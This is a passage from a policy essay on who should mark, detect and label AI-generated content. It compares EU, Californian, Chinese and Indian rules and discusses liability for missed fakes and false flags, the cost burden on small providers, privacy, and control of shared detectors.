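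| Clip A | No label required | "AI-generated" notice | No label required | Notice from January 2027 | Label |
| Clip B | No label required | "Suspected" notice if the platform notices traces | No label required | Notice only if the platform can still find standard origin data | Label if a reasonable check finds it |
| Clip C | No label required | Same as clip B | No label required | No notice required | Same as clip B |

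The EU column covers only the AI Act. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the largest platforms risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they manage systemic risks badly, but the DSA doesn't require a label on any particular video.

None of the five systems guarantees a label on clip B or clip C. For clip A, platforms that build a mark reader for California could switch it on in Europe and Japan at little extra cost. Similarly, Anthropic introduced a text watermark for the EU and applied it worldwide.

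### Arguments over who should act

In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, expected the EU's rules for providers to spread in this way. In 2023 the group had proposed that anyone offering a generator to the public should first have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its output, and that the detector should also be public. The EU's marking duty comes close to this proposal but doesn't make a detector a condition of release.

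Providers benefit from recognising their own output, because a model that trains indiscriminately on AI-made content gets worse. A private detector is enough for that, though, and a public one can drive customers away. Knott and colleagues cite a report that nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use it less if its text were detectable and a rival's were not. A company that releases a public detector alone therefore takes a commercial risk that a rule for all providers would mostly remove.

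Knott and colleagues (2024) consider who should have to use the detectors once they exist. Their answer depends on who would use them anyway. Schools and employers have reputations to protect, so Knott and colleagues would impose no duty on them. Search engines also depend on trust, but Google has little competition, so they think regulators should check whether it does enough. Social media companies have less reason to present themselves as reliable sources, and their users gain from posting in volume. Knott and colleagues therefore recommend legally requiring these companies to check every post and flag the AI content they find.

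Knott and colleagues would also have platforms publish how much AI content they find, let users opt out of it, and show fewer posts from accounts that mass-produce it for advertising money. If detection stops working, the platform should tell its users, so they don't take a missing flag as proof of human work.

These proposals depend on reliable tools being available, and Knott and colleagues want policymakers to focus on keeping false positives low. Tools can do that for images with a readable mark, but not yet for paraphrased text or most unmarked video. The case for a duty to read marks is therefore currently stronger than the case for a duty to judge every post by its content.

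Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues that people who take part in public debate have an interest in knowing which content is synthetic, both when they form beliefs and when they express themselves. Fisher similarly concludes that social media platforms should enforce a duty to label it. Chinese and Indian law come closest to this arrangement, because they make the uploader declare AI use and the platform act on it.

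Others would divide the duty between the companies that generate content and the platforms that distribute it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024), in *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, rated visible labels as poor and machine-readable marks as fair at reducing the harm from undisclosed AI content. They concluded that marks need accessible detectors both where people create content and where they distribute it. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes EU policy as moving in this direction, from labels that uploaders add voluntarily towards a system of origin records. It also cites the European Commission's election guidelines under the DSA, which recommend that a label stay on a post when others share it.

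Participants in the user study *Signals of Provenance* (2025) also disagreed about who was responsible. Some held creators responsible because they decide what to publish, while others wanted platforms to take the lead or both to contribute. One participant compared the problem to copyright, where platforms block infringing content and punish the uploader.

On YouTube, copyright owners can supply reference files, and software compares new uploads with them. Providers could do the same with fingerprints of their output, which would let a platform recognise a video that had lost its mark, such as clip B. Providers would have to keep a fingerprint of everything their models make, which is optional under the EU's code of practice.

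Lisinska and Castro oppose any labelling mandate, partly because people may believe a harmful fake if someone strips its label, while stripping the origin record from a genuine government video removes a reason to trust it but does little harm. They therefore want governments to set an example by adding origin records to their own publications.

The asymmetry is a good reason not to rely on marks to catch people who want to deceive. But platforms also have to preserve voluntary records for them to work, and in 2025 all eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the C2PA data. A rule like California's ban on stripping such data would therefore help the proposal by Lisinska and Castro. The two would also require political campaigns to disclose deceptive media, whether or not AI made it, which is sensible but wouldn't apply to the private person who posts the three test clips.

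### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who study accident law ask who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, trace this test to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who with Jon Hirschoff called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a factory could prevent a $1,000 accident for $100, and the victim could prevent it for $300. If the law makes the factory pay for such accidents, the factory will spend the $100. If the victim bears the loss, she will spend $300 to prevent the same accident.

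For a malicious deepfake, the cheapest cost avoider is the person who posts it, because she can refrain for free, while a platform has to pay for software or staff to find it. But the law often can't make her pay for the harm, as Spier and Van Loo point out, because she may be anonymous, live in another country or have too little money. The threat of liability then has little effect on her, so Spier and Van Loo turn to platforms. The same problem is a reason to treat an advertising agency differently from a private user. The agency has an address and assets, so the EU's disclosure duty for deployers can influence what it does.

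Spier and Van Loo also distinguish between harm to a platform's users and harm to bystanders. If users know that a platform is unsafe, some will leave, so the platform has a reason to protect them, though they won't leave over a fake that they never recognise. The politician in the test clips suffers whether or not she has an account, and the platform may earn advertising money from the video that harms her. The case for liability is therefore strongest where the victim is a bystander.

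Their article concerns liability for harm, and most AI content harms nobody, so it doesn't follow that platforms should pay for every missing label. The test is more useful when applied to each of the four tasks separately.

Providers can mark content at far lower cost than anyone else, because everyone later in the chain has to infer where it came from and will sometimes be wrong. Knott and colleagues suggest that a provider, which also has the prompts, could omit the mark when a person did much of the work. When a small app rents a model, the developer that runs the model can usually mark the output at the lowest cost, because it can add one mark for all its customers.

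Platforms are in the best position to read marks. The fake Haifa video had more than 700,000 views. If each viewer had spent a minute checking it, the checks would have taken over 11,000 hours in total, while the platform has to check an upload only once. Viewers can sometimes still read the marks themselves. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts from the platforms in September 2026, most of the metadata had gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools still recognised the companies' own files.

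Platforms also depend on the provider to supply reading software that works at their scale. Making only one of the two responsible leaves a gap. In the September test, 52 of the 59 uploads came from files with machine-readable signals, and the platforms labelled 34 of those 52 (65%). At that rate, they would have missed about a third of uploads even if every generator had marked its files. Instagram labelled 14 of its 17 uploads and X only 7 of the same 17, which suggests that cost is not holding the weaker platforms back.

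The platform can also show the label at the lowest cost, since it controls the screen and already has the result of the check. An honest uploader could declare AI use with one tick, and she may know more than the mark shows, for example that AI changed only the background. Her declaration is useful, but it can't be the only source of labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention studies in which people engaged less with AI-labelled posts, which gives even creators of harmless posts a reason to leave the box unticked.

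Nobody can detect unmarked content cheaply. A provider can search only its own files, and only if it stored them. A detector company has no inside knowledge of the generator and no control over the post. The platform is probably in the least bad position, because it knows the account's history and how fast the post is spreading. In the September test, Instagram and YouTube each labelled a file from the generator Luma, whose output had only a visible watermark, so platforms can already identify some content that has no machine-readable mark.

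Platforms should have to put more effort into checking posts that more people are likely to see. Suppose that a human review costs $1 and always finds a fake, that one post in 100 is a fake, and that each view of an unlabelled fake does a tenth of a cent of harm. Reviewing a post is then worthwhile if it is likely to get at least another 100,000 views, because 1% × 100,000 × $0.001 = $1. If a detector first selects the posts to review and 49% of its flags are right, as in the earlier example, the threshold falls to about 2,000 views.

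These numbers are invented, and real harm is much harder to price, but they show how a detector that is wrong half the time can still be good at choosing which posts people should check. The median deepfake that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in August had 160,000 views. Searches tend to bring up popular posts, so most deepfakes probably get far fewer views, but a duty that begins at a certain number of views would cover many of the ones people see.

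That leaves little for an independent third party to do under Calabresi's test, but its independence still matters. A provider that runs the only detector for its own output has an interest in a negative result when a fake causes a scandal, and a platform has a reason to overstate how much it labels. Nearly everything the public knows about labelling rates comes from outsiders who uploaded files of known origin and counted the labels. They could test detectors in the same way and help settle disputes over individual results.

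### Who pays for missed fakes and false accusations

A platform can miss AI content, or it can label human work as AI-made. If the law punishes one mistake much more than the other, the platform will choose settings that produce more of the one with the lighter penalty.

In the earlier example of a million posts a day, 10,000 of them AI-made, switching the detector from its strict to its loose setting catches 3,500 more AI-made posts but wrongly flags 8,910 more human-made ones. The loose setting is therefore cheaper for the platform if missing an AI-made post costs it more than about 2.5 times as much as a wrong flag (8,910 / 3,500).

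India's rules probably exceed that ratio by a wide margin for posts that could lead to a lawsuit, because a network that misses a fake can lose its safe harbour. Users can complain to the network about a wrong flag and then appeal to a government-appointed committee, which helps the individual but costs the network little.

China's penalties also encourage platforms to flag too much, as Tang's case over a wrongly flagged post showed. But the court expected the platform to explain the flag, which costs far more than restoring a post. If many users sued, wrong flags would become expensive enough to affect how readily platforms flag posts.

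An American user in a similar position has much less chance. Morrison Foerster (2025) describes *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a user sued X over a suspended account. A federal court in California held that X was protected by Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from many claims over users' content and its moderation, even though X had allegedly used an AI system to choose the account. Section 230 also generally protects a platform that leaves a user's fake up. American platforms therefore often face no liability for either mistake and choose the setting according to their own commercial interests. Section 230 is less certain to cover a false label, because a label is the platform's own statement.

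California's act mostly avoids the problem. It penalises a platform for overlooking standard origin data but not for missing an unmarked fake, so the platform has no reason to guess. A platform may still post a wrong notice, for instance if someone forges an IPTC field, but it can show exactly which data it relied on.

In the EU, a provider risks a fine for failing to mark AI output, but neither the AI Act nor the DSA sets a specific penalty for a wrong label. If a platform removes or demotes a post, the DSA generally entitles the user to an explanation, a complaint procedure and access to an independent dispute body. It is less clear whether a label alone triggers these rights. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no DSA guidance on how platforms should handle mislabelling.

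The public record has the same gap. Platforms report their moderation decisions to an EU database, but users can't filter it for labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of the decisions Instagram reported from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that nearly all of these were removals or demotions. Nobody can use the database to work out how often Instagram labels posts or withdraws a label after a complaint.

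Tang could sue because the platform's rules formed a contract with its users. Many people harmed by a wrong result have no contract with whoever produced it. A writer whom Anthropic's detector wrongly identifies as a Claude user may never have opened an account with Anthropic. The singer JKLN, whose distributor withdrew a song that she says she made herself, had a contract with the distributor but presumably none with the maker of any detector it used. The law could close this gap by requiring whoever acts on a result to justify it, even if another company supplied the software. The distributor or the newspaper would then have a reason to buy only detectors with published error rates.

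Platforms can also try to pass some of their costs back to generators. In the Hangzhou case about fake recommendation posts, the platform sued the companies behind the writing tool for unfair competition. According to the Hangzhou government, the court held that the authentic content the platform had built up was a legally protected competitive interest. The court awarded only 100,000 yuan, and the tool served only that platform, so the case is a weak guide to the liability of a general chatbot's provider when users sometimes post fakes. But a provider that designs a product to deceive a platform's users can't assume that only the people using the product are responsible.

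Lawmakers can discourage wrong flags by requiring platforms to pay compensation or explain their decisions, or they can make each wrong flag less harmful. China's "suspected" wording reduces the harm, as does YouTube's rule that lets creators remove a label based only on its detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues regard the YouTube rule as a possible answer to mislabelling. A general penalty for missing fakes would encourage wrong flags, but a penalty for failing to read a standard mark wouldn't, because a platform can avoid that penalty without flagging more human posts.

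### Small providers, private uploads and control of the detector

A duty on providers is hardest on small ones, because most of the cost is fixed. If marking output and running a detector cost €50,000 a year, a company that generates 50 million images pays a tenth of a cent per image, while one that generates 50,000 pays €1. A start-up might reasonably decide to block European users instead. Exempting small companies, as California first did, solves this but leaves unmarked generators available to anyone who wants them.

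Shared tools are a better answer. If the two developers behind most of the small image apps added the marks and ran the detectors, each app would have little to do except keep the mark intact. California already lets a provider send people to someone else's tool. Knott and colleagues propose that governments pay part of the cost for smaller companies. Apps that download a model and change it remain a problem, because the developer's mark may not survive.

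A platform that has to check every upload may also have to share its users' posts with other companies. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day, 10,000 of them AI-generated, and sends them all to a provider's detector. It would hand over 990,000 posts that people had made themselves, and it would do so again for every other provider it consulted. Some would be family videos meant for a few friends, and some might come from people with good reason to avoid attention. The EU's code requires providers to delete submitted content immediately, but users would have to trust them to do so.

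Signed metadata avoids this problem because a platform can read it on its own servers. For watermarks, providers could license the detection software to platforms, though a leaked copy would help people who want to remove the marks. An openly readable signpost would also reduce the problem, since the platform would send out only files that appear to be AI-made. End-to-end encrypted messaging services can't see the files, so the check would have to run on the user's phone. A duty to read marks on public posts is much easier to defend than one that extends to private messages.

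Shared detectors also raise the problem of who owns them. Connecting each of 103 providers directly to each of 20 platforms would take 2,060 connections, while connecting them all through one shared service would take 123. This difference is large enough that the market may well settle on one or two services. Google's SynthID is the obvious candidate, since several of Google's competitors already use it.

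Google also owns YouTube. If TikTok had to use Google's detector to meet a legal duty, Google could set the price and usage limits, and could see from the requests how much AI content its competitor receives. Google might never abuse this position, but a law that requires companies to buy a service should not let their competitor set the terms. Regulators could require equal access at cost, or have an independent body run the service. California's requirement for specifications from a standards body also helps, because any company could then build a reader.

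A shared watermark would also mean that one successful attack affected every generator using it, whereas attackers now have to defeat several watermarks. Using signed metadata alongside the watermark reduces this risk, as does keeping more than one watermark in use with a common way to query them. Multiple watermarks would cost somewhat more than one detector for everyone, but platforms would still need only one connection, and no single company would decide what counts as AI-made.
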